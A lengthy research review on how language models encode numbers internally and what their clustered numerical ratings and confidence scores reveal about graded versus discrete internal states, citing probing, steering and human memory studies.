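The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, so 9 is next to 0. A three-digit number needs three circles. For 385, the probe should find 3 on the hundreds circle, 8 on the tens circle and 5 on the units circle. For each circle, the probe calculates two coordinates from the activations, converts them to an angle and divides the angle by 36 to get the digit.

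The researchers fitted the probes to 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. The probes got every digit right for 91 percent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Mistral splits numbers into single digits, while Llama has one token for each number up to 999, so the digit encoding doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Probes for base 9 or base 11 were right at most 12 percent of the time. Probes for base 5 were right 67 and 72 percent of the time, perhaps because 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last digit in base 5.

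A probe that placed all the numbers up to 2,000 on a single circle almost never recovered the exact number. Levy and Geva conclude that the networks don't represent the value directly with enough precision for arithmetic. This test is much harder than the one for digits, though, because neighbouring numbers on the circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. An error of five degrees would still leave every digit correct, but it would put the whole number off by about 28.

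*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number. According to Levy and Geva, the predictions of such probes correlate highly with the true value but rarely match it exactly. The networks could therefore also hold a number's rough magnitude.

#### Changing one digit

Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes by repeating the number, and flipped the activations to the opposite side of one circle. This should change a digit by five, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model wrote the intended number in 15 percent of cases for the hundreds digit, 10 percent for the tens and 15 percent for the units. About half of the answers were close, for example with a digit that was off by one.

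Coming close is a weak standard for the hundreds digit, because an error of 100 still counts. A random number would meet it about 19 percent of the time, while the edits met it 47 percent of the time. For the units digit, a random number would almost never come close enough, so the 50 percent success rate there is better evidence. A similar edit based on a linear code for the whole value produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time. The circles evidently influence the output, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the network may also encode the same number in other ways.

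This kind of code is discrete because it breaks a number into separate digits. It doesn't explain why a model would give 85 more often than 87, because all ten positions on the units circle are equally spaced. Random errors in the code wouldn't explain the clustering either, since they would scatter ratings, turning some 85s into 75s or 82s.

### Size mixed with spelling

Models' judgments about numbers also show traces of both magnitude and digits. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, had six models rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from two kinds of distance. One is the number of digits that must change, appear or disappear to turn one numeral into the other.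 The other depends on size:

distance(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

The distance in size between two numbers is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger, apart from a tiny correction that allows for zero. By this measure, 199 and 200 are 0.005 apart, while 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart. By spelling, 100 is closer to 200 than 199 is, because it takes one digit change to reach 200 instead of three.

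On average, the size and spelling distances together accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the ratings. Size alone accounted for 61 percent and spelling alone for 21 percent. The balance varied widely between models, from 78 percent for size and 11 percent for spelling in Llama 3.1 70B to 43 and 36 percent in GPT-4o.

The balance between size and spelling also shifted with the prompt. When the researchers wrote each number as int(…), which marks an integer in code, size accounted for 65 percent and spelling for 16 percent. With str(…), which marks a string of characters, the figures were 41 and 31 percent. GPT-4o's original ratings grouped the numbers into blocks, with higher similarity inside a block than across its edges. These blocks disappeared when the prompt marked the numbers as integers, so at least some of the grouping depends on how the model interprets the numerals in that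 prompt and is not a fixed property of the numbers' internal code.

A number's spelling can affect models' decisions too. The researchers asked whether 685 or 791 was the closer match to a concentration of 785 parts per million. On questions like this, Llama 3.1 8B picked the number that looked more similar but was further away in 37 percent of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 0.02 percent.

### Jumps where numerals gain a digit

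Cacioli's study of numerals, which found extra separation at 10 and 100, allows a more precise comparison with the preferred values. He put numbers into sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", averaged each number's activations over four sentences and measured the distance between every pair of averages. He then compared these distances with two predictions:

smooth: |log x − log y|

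with a jump: |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y lie on opposite sides of the boundary

The table shows how much the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances rose when the prediction included the jump. It also shows how much of the variation in distance the boundary at 10 explained beyond the logarithmic scale. All figures are averages over the layers that Cacioli chose for his main analysis.

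| Model | Gain in correlation at 10 | Extra variation explained at 10 | Gain in correlation at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.032 | 6.7% | 0.305 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.023 | 5.0% | 0.319 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 14.5% | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 17.4% | 0.279 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.035 | 7.9% | 0.162 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 26.7% | 0.476 |

Including the jump improved the prediction in all of these layers in all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average of the other steps between 4 and 20. A purely logarithmic scale would give a ratio of about 1.05. At the control point, 15, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

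The base and post-trained versions of Llama gave similar results, so pretraining is enough to produce the jumps. Llama reads both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so the jumps don't require a change in the number of tokens. In Cacioli's other test, the numbers were temperatures, and the change in meaning from cold to hot at about 22 degrees produced no such jump. He notes that this boundary is vague, so a scale with sharply defined levels might behave differently.

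#### Whether there could be a jump at 90

On a scale from 0 to 100, the number of digits changes only at 10 and 100. Models rarely give a 10, but 100 was Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common confidence rating, so one of these boundaries is also a preferred value. The boundary can't explain much of Gemini's behaviour, though, because when Dai and Wang ended the confidence scale at 97, Gemini still gave multiples of five in more than nine out of ten answers.

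The digit circles suggest that smaller versions of the jump Cacioli found between 9 and 10 could occur at other multiples of ten. Going from 88 to 89 moves one digit by one place, while going from 89 to 90 moves two digits by one place each. If the circles are equally large, the second step is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as the first. The step from 99 to 100 moves three digits, so it is about 1.73 times as long as the step from 88 to 89.

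His control at 15 cannot test this, because only one digit changes between 14 and 15. Two digits change between 149 and 150, and the gain in correlation at that control point was small but positive (0.012 to 0.042). Cacioli suggests that the boundary at 100 may have influenced this result, but a small jump at each new ten would also fit it. His experiment around 100 used only 13 numbers from 70 to 130. If they were evenly spaced, they were all multiples of five, so the experiment could not compare 89 with 90.

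Even a clear jump between 89 and 90 would not explain why models prefer 90 to 91, because it would separate the eighties from the nineties but leave 90 close to 91. If numbers are encoded with digit circles, there should be no jump at 85 or 95, where only the last digit changes.

The jumps may also matter less to the output than their size suggests. In the post-trained Llama model, the only one he tested this way, Cacioli steered the activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers and measured how this changed the model's confidence when it compared two numbers. At layer 5, steering changed the difference between the two answers' logits by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, in the middle of the network, it changed the difference by 0.018. The jumps were clearest in the middle and later layers, where steering had little effect.

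### The dispute over continuity

Nothing in a network's design places 11 next to 10. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each number token has its own entry in the table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. Any order among the entries has to come from training. Researchers disagree about whether to call the result continuous, partly because they use the word differently.

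*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that convert a text into a single embedding. These models are used for tasks like search and do not write ratings. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear function of the embedding accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation in the number's value (R² ≥ 0.95). But the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings varied most, accounted for only 3 to 29 percent of their total variation. Across all the sets of numbers, this share was mostly below 40 percent, with a maximum of 44 percent.

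Davies and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent numbers as truly continuous values, but their measure tests whether the embeddings lie along one straight line, which is a stricter requirement than continuity. Embeddings that place digits on circles of equal size would fail this test even if a number could move smoothly around the circles. With three such circles, the embeddings would vary equally in six directions, so the first principal component would account for only about 17 percent of the variation.

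The high R² doesn't prove that the code is finely graded either. If a variable sorts evenly spread values into k equal groups and keeps only the group, a linear fit can still reach:

R² = 1 − 1/k²

Five groups are enough to produce an R² of 0.96. The paper, a two-page student abstract, also doesn't mention testing the linear functions on numbers not used to fit them.

It also found that when the numbers included negatives, the first principal component mainly separated negative from positive numbers, and magnitude came second. Jo and colleagues found that adding negative numbers to a rating scale shifted models' scores, particularly for toxicity. A separate code for the sign could contribute to that shift, but nobody seems to have tested this in the models that produced the scores.

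#### Inputs between tokens

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, make the opposing case. They gave existing models inputs that lie between ordinary tokens, without changing the models' weights. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each position combines information from earlier tokens in a step called attention. The researchers gave every token an adjustable duration d:

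y = (1/Z) × Σₖ dₖ × exp(sₖ) × vₖ

Here vₖ is the information from token k, sₖ measures how relevant that token is to the current position, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Setting every duration to 1 gives the ordinary calculation.

In one prompt, the word "apple" appeared four times and the model had to count the fruits. As the researchers shortened the duration of the four words, Llama 3 8B's most probable answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. This makes sense because four apples at half the normal duration have the same total weight as two at full duration. Across 200 counting tasks, six models gave on average 190 percent more distinct answers than they would have if duration had made no difference.

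The researchers also blended the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and asked whether the result was red. As the blend changed, the probabilities shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no".

This is good evidence that the networks can use inputs between tokens, but it doesn't show how they encode numbers. It also doesn't rule out internal groups, because a smooth function can be nearly flat in some places and steep in others. The counting experiment is more useful as another example of a smooth change making the most probable answer jump, as happens when a model writes ratings under greedy decoding. The prompt required a single digit, so the model could not answer 3.5.

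The two papers' findings are compatible because a code made of circles can vary smoothly, in the sense Marro and colleagues mean, without forming the single line that Davies and colleagues looked for.

### Multiples of five and ten

The most direct evidence on round numbers comes from Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*. They took the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to 999 in order and measured how strongly they repeat every T numbers:

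F(T) = (1/√1000) × Σₙ e(n) × exp(−2πin/T)

In the exponent, i is the imaginary unit. The result is large when the embeddings contain a pattern that recurs every T numbers. It peaked at T = 2, 5 and 10 in every language model tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Replacing the embeddings with a count of how often each number occurs in a training corpus also produced these peaks.

A peak at 10 in these counts shows that a number's frequency depends on its last digit, but doesn't show which last digit is most common. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports that round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate the numbers in pretraining text.

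A network whose number representations contain a repeating pattern may still be unable to pick out the multiples of ten, because other differences between the numbers may obscure the pattern. Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For a transformer with 300 million parameters, the probes scored 96 for division by 2, 64 for 5 and 85 for 10. An older type of network trained on the same text had an even stronger repeating pattern, but its probes scored no better than chance.

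They then altered the training text to find out why probes can read the remainders. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to the original frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes did no better than chance. When they swapped the numbers in one text for those in another, the score for division by 10 fell from 85 to 29. The network therefore learns these classes largely from the contexts in which numbers appear. For instance, people may use 80 and 90 as estimates in similar sentences, but the experiment doesn't identify which contexts matter.

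A network that can separate numbers by their last digit could raise the probability of all multiples of ten together. It could also favour numbers ending in 7, as models often do when they pick a number at random. The ability therefore doesn't explain why a model does one or the other. Fu and colleagues' networks learned to separate numbers this way in pretraining alone. But Ansari found that base models neither strongly favoured nor avoided round numbers when picking at random, so the ability apparently isn't enough to create a strong preference.

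Several open models also have distinct codes for the numbers between multiples of five. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used the wave-like patterns in these models' embeddings to recover the exact number with near-perfect accuracy. OLMo 2 32B was an exception, so the finding may not hold for every model. Where it does hold, the codes for 84, 85 and 86 are distinct, so confusion with 85 does not explain why a model never writes 84 or 86.

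### Before the number is written

Most of these experiments study numbers in a model's input. In Levy and Geva's intervention, for example, the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt. To give a rating, a model has to produce a number that does not appear in the text, and it may encode that number differently.

Arithmetic is more like rating, although a sum has one correct answer, whereas several neighbouring ratings may be equally defensible. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined the activations at the equals sign in sums of three-digit numbers, just before the model writes the result. It grouped the activations by the hundreds digit of the correct answer and found that they formed a more regular geometric pattern in deeper layers. A network can therefore organise its activations according to a number it has not yet written.

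Girrbach and colleagues, and Martorell and Bianchi, read activations just before a rating to look for quality and mood, not the number itself. Marjieh and colleagues came closer to studying the number in their similarity experiment. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the colon after "Rating:", immediately before the model writes a score from 0 to 1. They used 9,500 pairs of numbers to train the probes and 250,000 to test them.

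The probe for numerical distance correlated with the true distance at 0.917, and the probe for spelling distance did so at 0.650. So just before writing its rating, the network held a good deal of information about the quantities the rating should depend on. These correlations do not show that the network held a finely graded variable. For randomly chosen pairs of numbers, numerical distances are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so a variable with only three equally common levels could reach a correlation of 0.94.

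Levy and Geva's digit probes could provide a more direct test at the same position. If the probes showed a units digit of 0 or 5 before the model wrote a score out of 100, the rounding would have happened inside the network. If they showed a 3 or 7 and the model still wrote 85, the rounding would have happened later. Levy and Geva did not test the probes on numbers that a model is about to write, so the probes would first have to be shown to work there.

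## What clustered outputs can show about internal states

Language models give clustered answers when they grade essays, state their confidence or pick numbers at random, but the likely cause differs by task. The table compares seven cases.

| Task | Preferred values | What lay behind the written number | Explanation it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading texts | 90 and 95 for summaries, 65 for essays | The mean of ten answers agreed better with experts than one answer did on a five-point scale | Number habits from training, with some loss in decoding |
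| Stating confidence | 90, 95 or 100, depending on the model | Multiples of five held over 90 percent of the probability on the likeliest tokens | Training, because the preference exists before decoding |
| Picking a random number | 7, 17 or 42, depending on the range | An output distribution that was usually narrower after post-training | Post-training |
| Scoring political texts | 1, 6 and 8 on a nine-point scale | Probabilities whose average ordered the texts well | Decoding applied to uneven probabilities |
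| Judging answers while researchers read the activations | Scores near the top of the scale | Probe scores that found the better answer about as often as weighted scores did | Loss of detail before the number appears |
| Rating its own mood | One or two digits | A weighted rating that followed the probes more closely than the written digit did | Decoding, and activations that vary less after the question |
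| Reading numbers | None, though the codes jump at 10 and 100 | Distinct codes for neighbours such as 84, 85 and 86 | None, because the codes don't favour 85 over 87 |

The random numbers are the most useful case for judging what clustering shows about internal states, because they cluster even though the model has nothing to rate. In the rating tasks, decoding hides differences between texts that receive the same score, and training seems to determine which scores the model favours. Only Kumaran's analysis of the decision to abstain points directly to separate groups in the activations, and its statistics are doubtful.

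### From a few numbers to a few states

Someone who infers a few internal levels from a few written numbers relies on four assumptions:

1. The texts or questions differ finely enough that a sensitive rater would use many numbers.
2. If the model writes the same number for two texts, its output distributions for them are the same.
3. If the output distributions are the same, the internal states behind them are the same.
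4. Those internal states are the model's judgment of the text, and not a later stage that only selects a number.

If all four hold, few numbers mean few distributions, few distributions mean few states, and few states mean few levels of judgment.

Researchers can sometimes check how finely the rated material varies. Licht and colleagues had reference scores from human comparisons, and the models' scores clustered at values where the reference scores did not. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, which examines stated confidence, Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times and used the share of right answers to measure difficulty. Many other studies have no such measure, so some of their identical ratings may be correct.

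Identical ratings can come from different distributions. The second assumption fails for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B because, when they gave two answers the same rating in Wang, Zhang and Choi's study, the better answer often had the higher weighted score.

Different internal states can also produce identical output distributions. Kumaran and colleagues used probes to detect confidence at a token where steering had no effect, so a network could represent a judgment in fine gradations even if its output distribution took only a few forms.

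The last assumption is doubtful because a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal information about correctness. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The model's internal estimate of correctness could still have many levels even if its stated confidence had only three internal levels.

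Miao and Ungar describe their correctness probe as tracking graded accuracy, and it correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers. That correlation doesn't establish a graded internal state, because a variable with only two values could reach 0.87 if the shares were evenly spread.

The argument therefore doesn't prove that the internal states are discrete, but its conclusion could still be true.

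### Two networks that give the same answers

Psychologists who model confidence often assume that a graded quantity produces a small number of reported levels. *dynConfiR*, a software package for such models, uses this rule:

C = 1 + Σᵢ 1(c > θᵢ)

Here c is the internal confidence, and the θᵢ are K − 1 thresholds. The expression 1(c > θᵢ) equals 1 if c is above θᵢ and 0 otherwise. The reported level C is therefore one more than the number of thresholds that c exceeds.

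Suppose a network estimates an essay's quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, with thresholds at 0.875, 0.925 and 0.975. It writes 85, 90, 95 or 100, depending on how many thresholds the estimate exceeds. Essays at 0.88 and 0.92 both get a 90, although the network represents them differently until it applies the thresholds.

A second network could apply the same thresholds in an early layer and pass on only a level from 1 to 4, which later layers would translate into 85, 90, 95 or 100. The two networks would write the same number for every possible essay, so nobody could use their written scores on this scale to tell them apart.

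These networks differ only in where the finer information disappears. Theories of human memory face the same issue. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* explains that discrete-state models allow the evidence from memory to be continuous but assume that the mind sorts it into a few states, which then drive the decision. A claim that a language model's state is discrete must likewise specify a layer and a token, because the same network could be graded in layer 20 and discrete in layer 40.

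### Counting output distributions

The output distribution can rule out some discrete states that the written numbers cannot. Suppose that a variable s with K possible values is the only thing about a text that influences the rating. If the wording of the request stays fixed, the probability of each rating y depends only on s:

P(y | text) = g(y, s(text))

The function g stands for everything the network does after computing s. Because s can take only K values, g can produce at most K different distributions. This means there are at most K weighted averages, and greedy decoding can produce at most K written numbers.

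Even strongly clustered answers can therefore rule out that a few levels alone determine the rating. On Dai and Wang's MMLU questions, Qwen3-30B wrote 16 different numbers under greedy decoding and Llama 4 Maverick wrote 30. A single variable that determined those numbers would need at least 16 values in Qwen3-30B and 30 in Llama 4 Maverick. A variable with three values could account for the most common answers, but something else would have to produce the rest.

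The full distributions allow a stricter test. If a model has one internal state for each number it writes, all the texts that get an 85 must have the same distribution. Two such texts with clearly different probabilities are enough to refute the idea of one state per number. Commercial services may return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so an experimenter would first need to measure that variation and count only larger differences.

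Martorell and Bianchi recorded suitable data for such a count. For every mood rating, they read the probabilities of all ten digits, which together accounted for 99.9 percent of the probability on average. They did not report how many distinct distributions each model produced.

#### Other influences on the rating

Finding more than K distributions doesn't rule out a discrete variable that acts together with something else. Suppose that two essays have the same internal level, and that the logit of 85 exceeds the logit of 80 by:

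1 + 0.002 × number of words

The difference is 1.2 for a 100-word essay and 1.6 for a 300-word essay. If only these two scores are possible, 85 gets a probability of 76.9 percent for the shorter essay and 83.2 percent for the longer one, and the weighted scores are 83.8 and 84.2. Essays of many lengths would produce many different distributions, even though the network represented the same level of quality for all of them.

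To detect this, an experimenter could compare essays of equal length, or add neutral sentences to an essay and measure how far the distribution moves. The experimenter could also check whether differences between distributions with the same written score predict human judgments. They did in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tied pairs, so those differences are unlikely to come only from something irrelevant to quality. But a second discrete variable could also carry information about quality. If a network sorted style into three levels and factual accuracy into four, it could produce 12 distributions without any graded variable.

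A network with varying certainty about two categories, such as "good" and "bad", would also produce many distributions. Saying that it has only two internal states would be misleading, because its certainty is graded.

### The rescaling test

Changing the scale shows whether clusters follow positions on the scale or particular numbers. Suppose that a model's stated confidence has internal levels at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and that the model converts them accurately to whatever scale the prompt specifies. On a scale from l to u, a level r becomes:

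l + r × (u − l)

The next table gives the results for some of the scales that Dai and Wang used, rounded to whole numbers.

| Scale | Level 0.90 | Level 0.95 | Level 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| 0–97 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| 0–73 | 66 | 69 | 73 |
| 14–86 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| 7–79 | 72 | 75 | 79 |

On the scale from 0 to 73, none of the three levels falls on a multiple of five, yet 71 to 83 percent of the answers were multiples of five, depending on the model.

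The prediction fails even if the levels are not exactly at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's three most common values made up about 85 percent of its answers. If those values were any three of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, converting them accurately to the 0–73 scale would give three of 58, 62, 66, 69 and 73, none of which is a multiple of five. At most about 15 percent of the converted answers could then be multiples of five, compared with 76.8 percent in the experiment. The inconsistencies in Dai and Wang's figures are far too small to explain this gap.

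The scale from 7 to 79 is less useful because 0.95 converts to 75, so even a model that converted its levels accurately would write one multiple of five.

The clusters therefore mostly follow the numerals. When the scale changes, the ratings move to whichever positions on the new scale have round numbers. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model has fixed internal levels and reports them exactly. It is consistent with the model having learned in training to prefer certain numerals.

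The model could still have discrete internal levels if it rounded them to the nearest multiple of 5 when reporting. Levels at 66 and 69 would become 65 and 70, and a level at 73 would become 75, or 70 if the model stayed within the scale. A graded state would produce nearly the same answers. Any estimate between 0.875 and 0.925 rounds to 90 on the 0–100 scale and to 65 on the 0–73 scale, so all the questions rated 90 would move to 65 together, just as they would if they shared an internal level. Testing on the 0–73 scale can therefore show whether the model favors certain numerals or fixed positions on the scale, but not whether its internal state is discrete or graded.

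### Precedents in research on people

#### Detecting or guessing

Researchers on human memory have debated for decades whether recognising something is a matter of degree. Province and Rouder (2012), in *Evidence for discrete-state processing in recognition memory*, argue that it isn't. Their participants studied a list of items, then saw pairs of items, chose the one they thought they had studied and rated their confidence. In some pairs, neither item had been on the list, so the ratings for these pairs show how people use the confidence scale when they guess.

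According to the detect-or-guess theory, the ratings for all other pairs are a mixture:

P(rating) = d × P(rating | detected) + (1 − d) × P(rating | guessed)

Here d is the probability that the person detects the studied item. Studying an item more thoroughly raises d, but once the person has either detected the item or started guessing, the distribution of their confidence ratings depends only on which of these two states they are in.

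Suppose, as an invented example, that people give low, medium and high ratings 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time when they guess, and 0, 20 and 80 percent of the time when they detect the item. If d is 0.5, the mixture is 30, 25 and 45 percent. No value of d can raise the share of medium ratings above 30 percent. If memory instead varied smoothly in strength, moderately well-learned items could receive mostly medium ratings. Province and Rouder conclude that two states explain their data without any graded memory strength.

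Their evidence didn't come from clustering. People in the same mental state can give ratings across the whole scale, because even people who are all guessing may choose different numbers. Whether ratings cluster therefore doesn't show whether the state behind them is discrete.

Later tests gave conflicting answers. Kellen and Klauer asked people to rank several words by how likely they were to have studied them. If people merely guess when they fail to detect the studied word, learning it better should not affect how often they rank it second when they don't rank it first. According to *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, the results favoured a continuous process.

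In another study, Kellen and Klauer examined confidence ratings for studied words that people had failed to recognise. The University of Basel reports that this test favoured discrete states and needed fewer additional assumptions than earlier comparisons. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* notes that the two tests support opposite conclusions, and cites an earlier study in which some people seemed to rely only on a continuous process and others seemed to combine it with a discrete one.

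Discrete and graded processes may operate together. Aly and Yonelinas (2012), in *Bridging Consciousness and Cognition in Memory and Perception*, studied how people notice changes in complex images and concluded that a discrete state of conscious perception and a graded sense of knowing contribute independently to people's judgments. A language model could also combine a category such as "I don't know this" with a finer estimate for the questions it can answer.

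A rating distribution is easier to get from a language model than from a person, because the model computes the whole distribution for every text. A person gives a single rating in each trial, so psychologists must combine many trials to estimate the distribution.

#### Confidence without ratings

*Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions* (Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues, 2020) studied human confidence without asking anyone to rate it. Participants made two decisions in a row about whether a signal was above or below a reference value. They knew that the second signal would be above the reference if their first decision was correct and below it otherwise. *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete* (Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo, 2016) describes an early version of the experiment.

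Someone who was sure of the first answer should therefore have leaned towards "above" in the second decision. For an ideal observer with a probability p of having been right, the size of this lean is:

log(p / (1 − p))

The lean grows smoothly with confidence, from 0.4 when the observer is 60 percent sure to 2.2 when the observer is 90 percent sure. A person with only two or three levels of confidence would have only two or three sizes of lean. In the 2016 experiment, an observer model with two or three levels of confidence predicted the behaviour of nine participants better than the ideal observer did.

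That comparison alone can't establish discrete levels of confidence, because the ideal observer also has complete knowledge of the probabilities. People whose confidence varies smoothly may still fail to match it because they misjudge the probabilities. A fair test needs a third model, with graded but imperfect confidence.

The final study also concludes that confidence is discrete, but its evidence differs from the 2016 evidence. In *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, an account of how the research developed, the researchers say they found a flaw while preparing their data and code for publication and had to collect more data.

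The design would suit language models because it avoids numerical ratings. A model could answer a factual question and then choose between two options, where the correct option depends on whether its first answer was right. The probabilities of the two options would show how strongly the model favored one over the other, and a preference for 90 or 95 couldn't affect them. Kumaran's experiments on abstaining are similar, but he didn't vary the evidence for the second choice.

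#### Rounding in surveys

Economists usually assume the opposite, that a more precise belief lies behind a rounded answer. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of future events. They define rounding as reporting one value for any real number within an interval, a definition that makes this assumption.

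Manski and Molinari use a person's other answers to estimate how coarsely that person rounds. If someone answers a group of questions only in multiples of ten, an answer of 40 could stand for anything from 35 to 45. If the same person also gave a 35 or a 65, the interval shrinks to 37.5 to 42.5. They acknowledge that the real interval may be wider than the one they assign.

In a follow-up, *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) used answers from 2002 to 2014 and found that people's rounding patterns stayed fairly stable between waves of the survey. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5 percent did the opposite. Respondents also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. Rounding varied with the subject of the question, such as health or personal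 finances.

These patterns resemble those of language models, whose preferred values also change with the task. The human patterns show that the same person can use a finer scale for some questions than for others, so a coarse answer doesn't prove that the person can't give a finer one. But they don't show that each rounded answer comes from a precise belief. Manski and Molinari suggest that people may round to simplify communication or to convey ambiguity. Someone who answers 50 because they have no idea may not have a more precise probability in mind.

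### Experiments that could decide

The most informative experiments would change the judgment in small, known steps and look at more than the written number.

#### Finely graded texts

An experimenter could make versions of an essay with 0 to 40 spelling mistakes and have a model score each one. Suppose the model's internal estimate of quality falls steadily from 1.00 to 0.80 as mistakes are added, and the model rounds its written score to the nearest multiple of five. On a scale from 0 to 100, the written score would drop after about 5, 15, 25 and 35 mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 40, it would drop after about 13 and 38.

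If the network instead sorted the essays into three levels, with boundaries at 10 and 30 mistakes, the score on either scale could drop only at those two points. A drop might disappear on the shorter scale if two levels rounded to the same number, but it couldn't move. The weighted scores would also stay flat between the boundaries, unless the mistakes affected the rating in some other way.

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. In Rilke and Sliwka's typing task, GPT-5-mini's ratings followed a nearly straight line over 11 possible results, which is hard to reconcile with only three or four levels. Shaikh and colleagues varied the frequency of a loss from 0 to 100 percent, but the numbers in their prompt themselves affected the model's choice. Neither experiment compared where the jumps fell on different scales.

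#### Steering in small steps

Steering can change the internal state without changing the text. Miao and Ungar come closest to running the necessary experiment on stated confidence. They varied the steering strength from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and measured the average confidence at each step. They used the resulting curve to choose a strength for each question that would make the stated confidence match the model's estimated accuracy.

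For base models, the researchers describe the change in average confidence as approximately linear over a wide range of steering strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics questions, average confidence rose from 18.2 at a strength of −0.75 to 45.3 without steering and 85.8 at 0.75. Post-trained models behaved differently when the researchers steered them with directions from the corresponding base models. The post-trained Llama's average rose from 39.2 to 85.8 between strengths of −0.50 and −0.25, then by only 10 more points between −0.25 and 0.75.

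This steep rise could come from a jump between two internal levels, from a smoothly varying state close to a threshold, or from the upper limit of the scale. In this and the other steering studies, averaging can also hide jumps, and sampling at a temperature of 1 blurs them further.

The same experiment could distinguish these possibilities if researchers recorded the output distribution for each question at every step. If the state is graded and influences the rating, the probabilities should shift a little with each step, even while the written number stays at 90. If the state has a few stable levels, the probabilities should stay nearly the same over a range of strengths and then change abruptly.

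The steering must not push the activations far outside their normal range, where a network might behave abruptly for unrelated reasons. Kumaran and colleagues checked this and found that their changes stayed within the normal variation between questions. But they steered at only two strengths in each direction, too few to show the shape of the response.

#### Separate groups in activations

A test for separate groups should use different questions from those used to choose the direction. Kumaran looked for such groups in the decision to abstain, but nobody seems to have looked for them along a direction for essay quality or numerical confidence.

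Two groups can have clearly different averages and still form a single peak when combined. Two equally large bell curves of the same width form two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In Miao and Ungar's study, right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart along the direction for correctness. If the two groups met those conditions, their combined distribution would have a single peak.

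An experimenter could strengthen the test by steering the activations to a point halfway between those for high and low confidence, then following them through the later layers. The activations should move towards one of two states if those are the network's only stable ones, but stay near the middle and produce a medium rating if confidence is graded. Kumaran and colleagues inserted such an average, but their measurements can't distinguish between these outcomes.

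#### The same items on several scales

Dai and Wang, Jo and colleagues, and Li and colleagues have collected ratings of the same items on several scales. Their data could also show whether items that get the same score on one scale get different scores on another.

Suppose a model rounds to multiples of five and gives each of three answers a confidence of 95 on the 0–100 scale. The table shows what it would write on two shorter scales if its internal confidence were graded.

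| Internal confidence | 0–100 | 0–60 | 0–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.930 | 95 | 55 | 35 |
| 0.945 | 95 | 55 | 40 |
| 0.970 | 95 | 60 | 40 |

The three scales together distinguish answers that the first scale alone does not, because their rounding boundaries differ. If all three answers shared a single internal level at 0.95, each would receive 95, 55 and 40. In general, if a variable with K levels alone determines the ratings, it can produce at most K combinations of greedy ratings, however many scales the experimenter uses.

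Errors in converting between scales would create extra combinations of ratings, so the combinations must also predict something outside the ratings. For example, among answers given a confidence of 95, those rated 60 on the second scale should be right more often than those rated 55. The prompt should present the question and answer before it mentions the scale. The activations for that part of the prompt are then the same in every run, so the scale can affect only how the network uses them afterwards.
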